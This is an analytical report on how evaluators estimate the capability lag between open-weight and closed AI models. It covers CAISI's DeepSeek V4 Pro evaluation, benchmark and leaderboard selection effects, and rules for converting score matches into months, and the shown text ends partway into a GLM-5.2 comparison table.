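CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026. The evaluation used nine benchmarks in five fields. CAISI states that it committed to this suite beforehand and did not select tests by their results. It ran the model on cloud chips under its own control, with DeepSeek's recommended settings and maximum reasoning effort. To check for configuration errors, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond.

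These are CAISI's scores, in per cent, for V4 Pro and two closed models.

| Field | Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro | V4 Pro's gap to GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 (estimated) | 39 |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 74 | 7 |
| Software | PortBench | 78 | 60 | 44 | 34 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 5 |
| Science | GPQA Diamond | 96 | 91 | 90 | 6 |
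| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 79 | 63 | 46 | 33 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100 | 92 | 97 | 3 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 96 | 0 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 96 | 3 |

V4 Pro is within seven points of GPT-5.5 on six tests and more than 30 points behind on the other three. CTF-Archive-Diamond has 285 difficult hacking challenges. PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, tests whether a model can rewrite command-line tools in another programming language.

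Some of the gaps are small because both models score near the top of the scale. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-5.5's odds of a correct answer are about 2.7 times V4 Pro's, which is a bigger lead than the six-point gap suggests. But on the three tests with wide gaps, the odds ratio is between 4.4 and 5.2, so scores near the maximum don't explain the whole pattern. Contamination doesn't fully explain it either, because the hacking challenges are public and still show a wide gap.

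CAISI combined the results using item response theory, which gave GPT-5.5 a score of 1260, Opus 4.6 999 and V4 Pro 800. Opus 4.6's lead over V4 Pro corresponds to about three times the odds of solving a task. CAISI judged V4 Pro similar to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

V4 Pro looks closer to Opus 4.6 in DeepSeek's technical report (DeepSeek, 2026). V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 score 80.6 and 80.8 on SWE-bench Verified, and 90.1 and 91.3 on GPQA Diamond. V4 Pro leads 67.9 to 65.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. CAISI took these results to mean that V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both then two months old.

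DeepSeek itself made the more modest claim that V4 Pro's performance on reasoning tests suggested a lag of about three to six months. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* quotes that range and adds that the gap feels longer.

It isn't clear that DeepSeek chose its tests to flatter the model. It published V4 Pro's score of 57.9 on SimpleQA-Verified, a test of factual knowledge on which Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75.6. It also reported that V4 Pro came last of six models on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. DeepSeek couldn't have reported a PortBench score, because CAISI hasn't released the test. But a lag calculated from DeepSeek's list still leaves out the three tests on which V4 Pro did worst.

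### Criticisms of CAISI's method

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, attribute the large difference in CAISI's combined scores to the same three tests. Brand, who wrote most of the criticism, objects that outsiders can't see PortBench, that CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard, and that it ran only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond for V4 Pro.

CAISI disclosed all of this in its evaluation and estimated the full hacking score from the subset using item response theory, which can handle missing tasks if the tasks that were run are a fair sample. But CAISI gives no sample size or margin of error for that score, and its July report on another model still lists the 32% estimate.

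The weighting makes these problems matter more. CAISI gave each of the five fields equal weight, and each test equal weight within its field. If those weights applied to the nine tests above, the single tests of hacking and abstract reasoning counted for 20% each and PortBench for 10%. The three tests with wide gaps then made up half the total, compared with a third if all nine had counted equally. Weighting by field is still reasonable, since otherwise three similar mathematics tests would count for more than hacking and abstract reasoning combined.

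Brand also argues that CAISI's simple agent software doesn't show what models can do. An agent uses tools to work through a task in many steps, and the software that runs it controls which tools it has and when it must stop. Developers train their models to work in particular programs, such as Claude Code, and Brand would test each model in its preferred one. He cites the recent conversion of the software Bun from one programming language to another, a million-line change, as an example of what simple set-ups miss.

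CAISI uses the same software and budgets throughout to make its results comparable. Better software might help closed models as much as open ones, or more, so Brand's method might not shorten the lag. His co-author, Nathan Lambert, agrees that the benchmarks are imperfect but thinks closed models are further ahead than Brand does.

CAISI also has a possible conflict of interest, as an American government agency that compares American models with Chinese ones. Anyone can download V4 Pro and repeat the public tests, which limits how far CAISI could bias those results, but nobody outside CAISI can repeat PortBench. Some of CAISI's findings favoured DeepSeek. It called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and found it cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven tests.

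Committing to a suite beforehand is also more convincing if outsiders can check the date. CAISI says it did so but doesn't point to an earlier public list, and its suite has changed over time. Only four of the nine tests it used for V4 Pro were among the eight it used for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, and the three V4 Pro tests with wide gaps were all new.

But the older results show a similar pattern. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 84% on the science test GPQA, close to GPT-5's 87%, but only 40% on the hacking test Cybench, where GPT-5 scored 74%. So CAISI's choice of new tests can't be the only reason open models look weaker at hacking than at science questions.

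By July, CAISI no longer listed ARC-AGI-2 among its tests and had added ExploitBench. This change could partly explain why it found a shorter lag, six months, for GLM-5.2.

### How test conditions change a score

On SWE-bench Verified, V4 Pro scored 80.6% in DeepSeek's tests and 74% in CAISI's. CAISI notes that its scores on this test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, agent software and token budget. But the gap was smaller for Opus 4.6, which scored 80.8% in DeepSeek's table and 79% in CAISI's. As a result, V4 Pro was almost level with Opus 4.6 in DeepSeek's results but five points behind in CAISI's.

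A model's reasoning effort, meaning how long it may think before answering, can matter much more. DeepSeek tested V4 Pro at three levels.

| Test | No extended reasoning | High effort | Maximum effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 72.9 | 89.1 | 90.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 7.7 | 34.5 | 37.7 |
| HMMT, February 2026 (mathematics) | 31.7 | 94.0 | 95.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 73.6 | 79.4 | 80.6 |
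| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 59.1 | 63.3 | 67.9 |

Comparing one model at maximum effort with another at a low setting would give a meaningless lag. Matching the names of the settings isn't enough, because each developer decides what "high" means. Testing every model at its highest setting is fair for comparing the best each can do, but comparing value for money requires testing at equal cost.

Agents also need a limit on how many tokens they can use. CAISI allowed the equivalent of 500,000 tokens per task on SWE-bench Verified and one million on PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, using this formula:

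weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Total input grows quickly because an agent usually rereads its earlier work at each step. An agent that writes 200,000 tokens, receives 400,000 different tokens and reads ten million in total uses 200,000 + 92,000 + 200,000 = 492,000, which is just within the smaller budget. A strict budget measures efficiency as well as ability, because a wordier model may run out before finishing a task it would have solved with more time.

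Evaluators who agree on a budget can still use different agent software. DeepSeek used its own program, which gave V4 Pro a command line and a file editor and allowed up to 500 steps. CAISI used a basic agent from Inspect, a testing toolkit. Because they also used different budgets, their SWE-bench scores don't show how much the software affected the results.

The wording of the prompt can also change a score. For the mathematics tests in its July 2026 report on GLM-5.2, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that asked for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. Without it, scores were 5 to 10% lower. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 on OTIS-AIME-2025, so without the prompt it would have scored roughly 89 to 94 and fallen behind V4 Pro's 97.1. The mathematics scores for V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 match those from May, which suggests that CAISI didn't retest those models with the new prompt.

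It is reasonable to give a model the prompt its developer recommends, but only if the other models get the same chance. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) studied embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. Most had reported scores higher than their median score across a range of plausible prompts. The developers may not have intended this, since it is natural to publish the result from the prompt that worked best during development.

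Where a model runs can also affect its results. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro and ran them itself, but had to use cloud services for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. It warns that the Chinese developers' own services might give different results, especially on tests of security and safeguards. Service problems can also leave scores missing. DeepSeek left some scores blank for the open models Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 because their services were too busy, and skipped GPT-5.4 on tests of very long documents because many requests failed.

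The host also chooses the numerical precision, or how many bits it uses to store each of the model's parameters. Using fewer bits makes a model cheaper to run but can make it less accurate. CAISI ran the 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 instead of the original 16-bit one because Z.ai appears to serve the 8-bit version to its own users. It then reproduced Z.ai's scores on GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026 to check that the lower precision hadn't significantly weakened the model.

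A model that refuses a hacking task fails it, so safeguards can lower a model's score even when it is able to do the task. For the capability tests in the July report, and in the later assessment of Kimi K3, CAISI used versions of the closed models with system-level safeguards, which are filters separate from the model itself, turned off. The models could still refuse tasks because CAISI did not remove the refusals they had learned in training.

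With the filters off, Opus 4.8 scored 38% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. If the filters had blocked enough of Opus 4.8's attempts, GLM-5.2 could have appeared to match it without being as good at hacking. Turning the filters off is therefore right for measuring when an open model matches a closed one's abilities.

### Selection in human-preference rankings

Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard run by LMArena, ranks models by public vote. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. A statistical method then turns the wins and losses into scores that account for each opponent's strength.

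When Meta released its open-weight Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", in an announcement that Willison quotes. That version ranked second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, but *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* points out that it wasn't the model Meta had released. LMArena published more than 2,000 head-to-head results, in which Llama 4 consistently gave longer, more formatted answers, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please voters.

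Meta did label the entry experimental, and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the leaderboard's rules did not specifically forbid customised models. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks.

Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the released model 15th of the 101 models tracked at the time, with an ECI score of 132. An analyst who used the second-place result instead would have concluded that open models had almost caught up.

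Developers can also gain by testing several versions of a model in private and releasing only the one with the highest score. Each score is partly luck, so the highest is likely to be too high. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found 27 private Meta models on the Arena in the run-up to Llama 4, and ten from Google between January and March 2025.

To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069. Four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

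LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' scores were within each other's margins of error, and that any developer could test models privately, as far as capacity allowed. It estimated that testing 50 versions would add only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this gain would fade as new votes came in. Singh and colleagues had simulated much larger gains, but their paper gives inconsistent figures, about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena's technical response, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulated result depended entirely on how much variation Singh and colleagues had assumed.

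The margins of error give a rough check. If a score has a 95% margin of 20 points either way, its standard error is about 10 points. The best of 27 identical copies would then score about 20 points too high on average, which is well short of 100 but enough to move a model past several others. More votes would shrink the error.

LMArena also argues that choosing the best of several different versions is legitimate, because the chosen version really is better. That is true if the developer releases that version and new votes confirm its score. Willison was disappointed that LMArena, in its first response, skipped over the point he found most interesting, which was that companies could test dozens of models and publish only the best score.

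As with contamination, the effect on the lag depends on whether the open or the closed model's score is more inflated. Singh and colleagues estimate that developers of closed models received 61% of the Arena's data, which they could use to learn what voters like. A lag based on these rankings should use only the version that people can download, and only votes cast after the developer chose that version.

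### Running a fair comparison

1. Name the tests first, along with their weights, the settings and the rule for a match, in a public document with a date. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) shows how to include models that don't exist yet. On 25 March 2026, the researchers fixed their datasets, 11 test configurations and rules for excluding results. They also defined which future models from four companies would qualify, and six later did. When a test becomes too easy, evaluators can announce its replacement before the next model comes out and run both tests once, which shows how much the change affects the lag.

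2. Run the original and the follower in one set-up, with the same version of each test, agent software and token budget. If a developer recommends a special prompt or program, do a second set of runs in which every model gets its developer's preferred set-up. If the lag is four months in one and seven in the other, publish both.

3. Reproduce at least one score that each developer has published. The check should include an agent task if the comparison does. CAISI matched DeepSeek's result on GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice questions, yet its SWE-bench score was still more than six points lower than DeepSeek's.

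4. Report every result, including failed runs, blank entries and private versions that someone tested and dropped. If a score comes from a subset of tasks, give the number of tasks and the margin of error, and recalculate the lag without that test.

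## Turning matches into a number of months

Even with fair scores and reliable dates, you need a rule for turning them into months. Moonshot AI released the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. The same scores and dates put it 4.1 to 8.4 months behind closed models, depending on the rule.

### The main procedures

*How far behind are open models?* runs a separate clock for each score on each test:

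1. Set thresholds for each benchmark, usually every 5 percentage points from 5% upwards.
2. Start a clock on the day the first closed model crosses a threshold.
3. Stop it on the day the first open model crosses the same threshold.
4. If the same two models start and stop several clocks on one benchmark, count them once.
5. Drop the result if a major model that the benchmark left out would probably have changed the gap significantly.
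6. Plot each remaining lag at the open model's release date and draw a smooth curve through the points.

These clocks measure how long a gap lasted, which can be longer than the time by which the open model that closed it trails the frontier. One reader asked why Kimi K2.5 appeared ten months behind on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2, when Grok 4, a closed model that had outscored it, was less than seven months old. The researchers replied that Kimi K2.5 was less than ten months behind, but that they had counted the gap it closed, which had been open for about ten months.

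Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate averages over days instead. For each day, Epoch AI counts back to the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than the best open one, and the published lag is the average of these intervals. For its October 2025 estimate, Epoch AI plotted the open and closed frontiers as lines on a chart and averaged the horizontal distance between them over every score both had reached.

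CAISI compares models by ability and release date. It measures the lag either as the time between trend lines fitted to the leading models or as the time back to the release of an earlier model with about the same ability, such as GPT-5 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The UK AI Security Institute pairs each open model with an earlier closed model that did about as well on its cyber tests, and takes the time between their releases as the lag. yaroslavvb also measures the time between releases, but only for open models that beat every earlier open model, which leaves 23 of the 324 tracked.

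### Five lags for one model

The table applies five such rules to Kimi K2.6, which Epoch AI scores at 151.6. None of the five accounts for the scores' margins of error.

| Rule | Where the count starts | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Clock on one level, GPT-5's 150.0 | GPT-5's release, 7 August 2025 | 8.4 |
| Pair with the last record-holder it outscores | GPT-5 Pro's release, 7 October 2025 | 6.4 |
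| Trend line through the closed record-holders | The line reaches 151.6 in early October 2025 | 6.4 |
| Look back to the first closed model that scored higher | Gemini 3 Pro's release, 18 November 2025 | 5.0 |
| Pair with the closed model closest in score | Gemini 3 Flash's release, 17 December 2025 | 4.1 |

The trend line is a straight line fitted to the eight closed models that set a new record between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. It rises by about 14 points a year.

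The 8.4 months is the period when only closed models had reached GPT-5's level. The 5.0 months is how long closed models had been ahead of Kimi K2.6's level, which is a little higher than GPT-5's. Either figure can be right, as long as the analyst says which one it is.

The trend line gives a longer lag than the look-back because the closed frontier jumped from 150.2 to 153.5 when Google released Gemini 3 Pro. The line is drawn as if closed models had passed through 151.6 on the way up, but no closed record-holder ever had that score.

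Pairing by closest score is the weakest of the five rules because it can match an open model with a closed model that was not at the frontier when it was released. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, came out a month after Gemini 3 Pro, which had scored higher. By releasing a weaker model later, a closed developer can make an open model look closer to the frontier than it is.

### How long GPT-5 went unmatched

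Finding when an open model matched GPT-5's score of 150.0 requires checking every row of the table for open-weight models that scored at least as high. Every row matters because the table isn't in date order and a developer's best-known model isn't always its first to reach a score.

Kimi K2.6 is the first open-weights model in the table to score 150 or more. It came out 256 days after GPT-5, a lag of 8.4 months. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max Preview scored 150.2. The table doesn't show how people could access it, but it came out on the same day as Kimi K2.6, so it doesn't change the lag. Another Alibaba model, Qwen 3.6 Plus, came close in March with 149.1, and people could use it only through an interface.

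That is the lag if a follower must score at least as high as GPT-5 to count as a match. The lag is shorter if a slightly lower score also counts.

| Points below GPT-5 that still count | First follower | Its score | Released | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 20 April 2026 | 8.4 |
| 0.1 | GLM-5.1 | 149.9 | 7 April 2026 | 8.0 |
| 2 | Kimi K2.5 | 148.2 | 27 January 2026 | 5.7 |
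| 4 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 146.5 | 1 December 2025 | 3.8 |

GLM-5.1 is only 0.06 points behind GPT-5, and the scores are far too imprecise to tell the two apart. The table also leaves the access column blank for GLM-5.1, so an analyst would have to confirm elsewhere that its weights were available by 7 April before using the 8.0-month figure.

The margin has such a large effect because strong open models arrive months apart. If the frontier gains 15 points a year, 1.8 points equal about six weeks of progress. But counting Kimi K2.5 as a match for GPT-5, which it trails by 1.8 points, shortens the lag by 2.7 months.

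Some margin is reasonable, since a difference of a tenth of a point means nothing. But the margin has to be set before anyone looks at the results. Otherwise an analyst could choose any lag from under four months to over eight and defend it.

### How Epoch AI decides that two models are level

Epoch AI uses bootstrap resampling, rather than a fixed margin, to test whether the data can rule out that the open model is better.

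An ECI score is uncertain partly because it depends on which benchmark results happen to be available. To see how much the scores could vary, Epoch AI builds a new set by drawing results at random from its full set, with replacement, so some results appear more than once and others not at all. It recalculates every model's ECI from the new set, then repeats the process with other random sets.

It counts the open model as having caught up if that model outscores the earlier record-holder in at least 5% of the sets.

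Both scores in each comparison come from the same random set because much of the uncertainty affects both models in the same way, so the difference between their scores is more certain than either score. Checking whether two published error ranges overlap is a much cruder test. For example, DeepSeek's R1 of May 2025 scores 142.2, with a range that extends up to 148.2, while GPT-5's range starts at 146.4. Counting that overlap as a match would mean that an open model matched GPT-5 ten weeks before OpenAI released it.

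The 5% rule is lenient, and worse data makes it more lenient. Suppose an open model scores 4 points below a closed one, and the errors follow a bell curve.

| Standard error of the difference | Share of sets in which the open model wins | Does it count as a match? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 2% | No |
| 3 points | 9% | Yes |

The open model is no better in the second row, but its score is less certain. With a standard error of 2 points, an open model can be up to 3.3 points behind and still count as a match. With a standard error of 3 points, it can be up to 4.9 points behind. At 15 points a year, that difference is about 1.3 months of lag. New open models often have few test results, so their error bars tend to be wide, and testing them more thoroughly could make the measured lag longer.

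Under this lenient rule, Epoch AI's average for early 2026 is four months. The average rises to six months if the open model's best estimate must be higher. The four-month figure is useful for judging whether open models could plausibly have caught up by now, and the six-month figure is better for estimating when they probably caught up.

An analyst could also require the open model to win in 95% of the sets. Wide error bars would then make the lag longer instead of shorter. Publishing the lag under both the 5% and the 95% rule would show how much it depends on uncertainty in the scores.

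### The estimate of October 2025

Epoch AI's earlier estimate covers January 2023 to October 2025. The average lag was 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The headline figure is three months. The average gap in score was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14.

It also counted an open model as a match if the difference in scores was not statistically significant. DeepSeek-V2 therefore matched GPT-4 after about 14 months, although it scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126. If an open model had to score at least as high as GPT-4, the first match would be Llama 3.1 405B, after 16 months.

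In mid-2024 the rule gave a gap of zero months. Epoch AI rated Llama 3.1 405B as level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. But in the October table Llama scored 128.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130.0. If we take the scores at face value, Llama was more than two months behind when Meta released it on 23 July, because GPT-4o, which scores 128.4, had come out on 13 May.

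Epoch AI describes the four-month gap of early 2026 as slightly larger than the earlier one. This is weak evidence that the gap has grown, because four months is well inside the earlier interval and the method changed. The October estimate averages over scores and leaves out any score that open models had not yet reached. The May estimate averages over days and includes the current wait.

### Why eight points don't equal four months

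At 15 points a year, Epoch AI's average gap of 8 points for early 2026 converts to:

8 ÷ 15 × 12 = 6.4 months

The conversion gives 6.4 months, while the measured lag is four months. Most of the difference comes from the 5% rule for ties. The conversion counts all 8 points of the gap, whereas the rule ignores any part that could be due to error. Without the rule, the measured lag is six months.

The missing 2.4 months correspond to about 3 points at the same pace, so an open model could be roughly 3 points behind an earlier record-holder and still count as matching it.

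The rest of the difference is too small to interpret, because the frontier moves in jumps, the published figures are rounded, and the pace is an estimate. The gap in score has a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points, which converts to 5.6 to 8.8 months. A converted figure is useful as a check on the measured lag. When the two are far apart, the rule for ties is the first thing to look at.

### Looking back and looking forward

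A lag can describe the past or the future. It can be how long ago closed models first reached the level that open models have now reached, or how long open models will take to match today's best closed model.

A single completed match, such as the 4.3 months from o1-preview to DeepSeek R1, gives the same lag whether you measure forward from the earlier release or backward from the later one. The direction only affects whether you plot that lag at o1-preview's release in September 2024 or at R1's in January 2025. *How far behind are open models?* measures backward, so it plots the lag at January 2025.

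The choice matters when looking for a trend across many matches. Suppose an analyst in late May 2026 plots every completed lag at the closed model's release date. Any closed model from January 2026 on the chart must have a lag under five months, because less than five months have passed since its release. Closed models with longer lags aren't on the chart yet, so the right-hand side will show lags getting shorter even if the true lag hasn't changed.

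Plotting lags at the open model's release date avoids this. When an open model comes out, the analyst already knows when closed models reached its level, however long ago that was. The latest lags are therefore comparable with earlier ones, though they don't predict how long the current leading models will stay ahead.

### Closed models that nobody has matched yet

An estimate of future lag has to include the censored cases, which are the closed models that no open model has matched yet. Suppose you check today which of six closed models an open model has matched.

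| Closed model | Months since release | Months until an open model matched it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 7 |
| B | 12 | 3 |
| C | 10 | 4 |
| D | 9 | Not yet |
| E | 8 | Not yet |
| F | 5 | Not yet |

If you drop D, E and F, the remaining lags are 3, 4 and 7 months, and the median is 4 months. That can't be typical, because open models matched only two of the six within four months. Dropping the unmatched cases removes mostly long lags, which makes the median too short. Treating D, E and F as matched today would also make it too short, because their real lags will be longer.

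Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, keeps these cases for as long as they provide information. The most common version, the Kaplan–Meier method, works out the share of models still unmatched after each number of months:

1. At 3 months, an open model matches one of the six. The share still unmatched is 5/6, or 83%.
2. At 4 months, an open model matches one of the remaining five. The share falls to 83% × 4/5 = 67%.
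3. At 5 months, F leaves the calculation, because nobody knows what will happen to it next. The share doesn't change.
4. At 7 months, an open model matches one of the three that are left. The share falls to 67% × 2/3 = 44%.

The median lag is the point at which the share first drops below half, which is 7 months instead of 4.

The method assumes that the unmatched models are as likely to be matched as the others were at the same age. If the newest closed models are unusually hard to match, even 7 months will be too short.

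The real data has many censored cases. These are the closed models that set a new ECI record from April 2025, with their position on 28 May 2026, when Epoch AI's analysis ended. An open-weight model counts as a match here only if it scores at least as high as the closed model.

| Closed model | Released | ECI | First open-weight match | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.3 | Kimi K2.5 | 9.4 |
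| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 148.1 | Kimi K2.5 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | Kimi K2.6 | 8.4 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.2 | Kimi K2.6 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 | None | More than 6.3 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 154.2 | None | More than 5.5 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 | None | More than 3.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 156.6 | None | More than 3.2 |
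| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 157.7 | None | More than 2.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 159.4 | None | More than 1.1 |

The four completed lags average 8.0 months. Survival analysis can't improve much on that average yet, because all six unmatched models had been out for less time than the shortest completed lag. But one of the six, Gemini 3 Pro, does add some information, because like the four matched models, it had gone at least six months without being matched by any open-weight model in the table.

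The four lags are also weaker evidence than four independent lags would be, because they come from only two releases. Kimi K2.5 matched both o3 and o3-pro, with a margin of less than a tenth of a point over o3-pro, and Kimi K2.6 matched both versions of GPT-5. A delay to one release could therefore have lengthened two lags.

The four-month average is therefore a poor forecast of when an open model will fully match a new closed one. For GPT-5, it would have predicted a match in early December 2025. DeepSeek-V3.2 arrived at that time, but it counts as a match only if a follower can be 4 points behind. The wait for an open model that scored at least as high as GPT-5 was more than twice as long.

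### Models without scores

A model that nobody has tested can't end a lag, however good it is. DeepSeek's V3.2-Speciale, released on 1 December 2025, has no score. If it would score 150 or more, GPT-5's lag would be 3.8 months instead of 8.4. DeepSeek V4 Pro has no score either, but it can't shorten GPT-5's lag because it came out four days after Kimi K2.6, which had already matched GPT-5. It could still have matched Gemini 3 Pro, in which case Gemini 3 Pro's lag would be 5.2 months and no longer censored.

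It is hard to predict which missing models would change the measured gap. In October 2025, Epoch AI warned that the gap probably looked larger than it was, because MiniMax-M2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had too few test results for a score. It expected both to score higher than the May 2025 version of R1. In the later table, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8, slightly below R1's 142.2, and MiniMax-M2 still has no score.

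Epoch AI was right that a better open model existed. The reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, which the warning didn't name, was released in July 2025 and scores 145.8. Closed models first passed R1's score in December 2024 and Qwen3's in April 2025. Including Qwen3 therefore shortens a strict look-back by about four months for any day in autumn 2025.

Analysts should list the untested models that could change the result and calculate the lag with and without them. *How far behind are open models?* drops such cases, which avoids some errors but makes the result depend on someone's judgement of how untested models would have scored.

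### Luck and uneven releases

Test scores vary by chance, so the first model to cross a threshold is often one that scored above its real ability, which makes the crossing date too early. *How far behind are open models?* calls this a winner's curse and warns that it could favour closed models because benchmarks usually test more of them.

Suppose the threshold is 50%, and a model with a real ability of 48% is measured with a standard error of 2 points. It has a 16% chance of crossing the threshold by luck. If evaluators test five closed models like this but only one open model, the chance that at least one closed model crosses is 58%, compared with 16% for the open model. The closed frontier is then more likely to appear to reach 50% too early, which makes the measured lag too long.

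Running a test several times reduces this kind of luck. Epoch AI ran each model 16 times on the science test GPQA Diamond and 8 times on the mathematics test MATH Level 5. The researchers suggest that a more careful analysis could use the ECI to estimate how much luck remains.

The timing of releases also affects the result. Suppose the closed frontier rises steadily, and every six months an open developer releases a model that is three months behind at release. Just before the next release, the gap has grown to nine months. The average over all days is six months, but an analyst who measures only on release days will get three.

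Kimi K2.6 was 5.0 months behind on its release day, by the look-back rule without a margin. By 28 May its lag had grown to 6.3 months, although its score had not changed. yaroslavvb measures lag only on days when an open model sets a record, so those lags are shorter than a daily average of the same data would be. The release-day lag is better for judging how close a developer got, while the daily average better describes what someone who relies on open models can expect at a random moment.

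### When old scores change

Combined scores such as the ECI can change long after a model's release, because each update adds test results and recalculates all the models' scores together. The first version of Kimi K2, from July 2025, scores 134.8 in Epoch AI's table of October 2025 and 140.6 in its table of May 2026. GPT-5 scores 150.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130.0 in both tables, so the whole scale hasn't moved up.

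On the October scores, the first closed model to beat Kimi K2 was o1-mini, released in September 2024, which puts Kimi K2 10.0 months behind on its release day. On the May scores, the first was o1, released in December 2024, which puts Kimi K2 6.8 months behind. Moonshot AI hadn't changed the model, so the 3.2-month difference comes from the change in scores.

Recalculating every score is still better than combining old and new ones. If an analyst took Kimi K2's score from October and a closed model's from May, the lag would partly measure the difference between the two tables. But recalculated scores can misrank old models. yaroslavvb scores every model on one recent version of the Artificial Analysis index, which ranks Solar Mini, a small model from early 2024, above Llama 2 70B and other open models that were stronger at the time. yaroslavvb removed Solar Mini by hand because it would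 otherwise have counted as the best open model of its day.

Anyone who publishes a lag should therefore keep a dated copy of the scores used to calculate it. When the scale changes, they can recalculate old lags from the new scores before claiming that the lag has grown or shrunk.

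## Why published estimates of the open-closed lag disagree

Since late 2024, researchers have published estimates of the lag between open and closed models that range from about two months to almost two years. Epoch AI alone has given figures of about a year, three months, four months and, for hacking, six to seven months. Most of the spread comes from choices about dates, tests and matching rules rather than from disagreement about how good open models are.

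Two of the estimates below are from autumn 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses the Cyber ECI, a cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's index. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, fitted trends to METR's measurements of the length of tasks that models can complete. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes Mozilla's estimate and notes that Mozilla campaigns for open models and that its chief technology officer called the report partly advocacy.

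| Estimate | Groups | Models or period | Tests | What counts as a match | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, November 2024 | Open, closed | Models since 2018 | Separate benchmarks | Similar result on one benchmark | 5 to 22, about 12 overall |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open, closed | January 2023 to October 2025 | ECI | No significant difference | 3.5 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Chinese, American | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Suite covering five fields | Similar ability | 8 |
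| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open, closed | January to May 2026 | ECI | Open model wins in at least 5% of resampled sets | 4 |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | Open, closed | 23 record-setting open models | Artificial Analysis index | First closed model with at least the same score | 2.2 to 9.8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Chinese, American | GLM-5.2 | Suite covering four fields | Similar ability | 6 overall, 4 on hacking |
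| AISI, July 2026 | Open, closed | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks and simulated attacks | Similar performance | 4 to 7 |
| *How far behind are open models?*, 2026 | Open, closed | Open models up to 2026 | 17 separate benchmarks | First open model past the same score | 4 to 6 public, 8 to 10 private |
| Cloutier and colleagues, August 2026 | Open, closed | First leading closed model of three eras | Average of a few tests per era | Average at least as high | 19.7, 8.5, then 4.8 to 6 |
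| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open, closed | Data to 1 September 2026 | METR's tasks | Distance between fitted trends | 4.4 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Open, closed | GLM-5.3 | Cyber ECI | Closed models nearest in score | 6 to 7 |

Only CAISI compares countries rather than open and closed models. Both Chinese models it tested have open weights, so this difference doesn't explain why its lags are longer.

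Similar figures can also come from different methods. Mozilla's 4.4 months is the distance between two fitted trends, with no allowance for ties, while Epoch AI's four months depends on a lenient rule for ties. The fairer comparison is with the six months that Epoch AI gets without that rule, though Tom's Hardware describes the 4.4 months as in line with the four.

### GLM-5.2, from two months to nearly seven

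Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. Five comparisons from that summer pair it with five different closed models.

| Basis | Closed model it matched | Released | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
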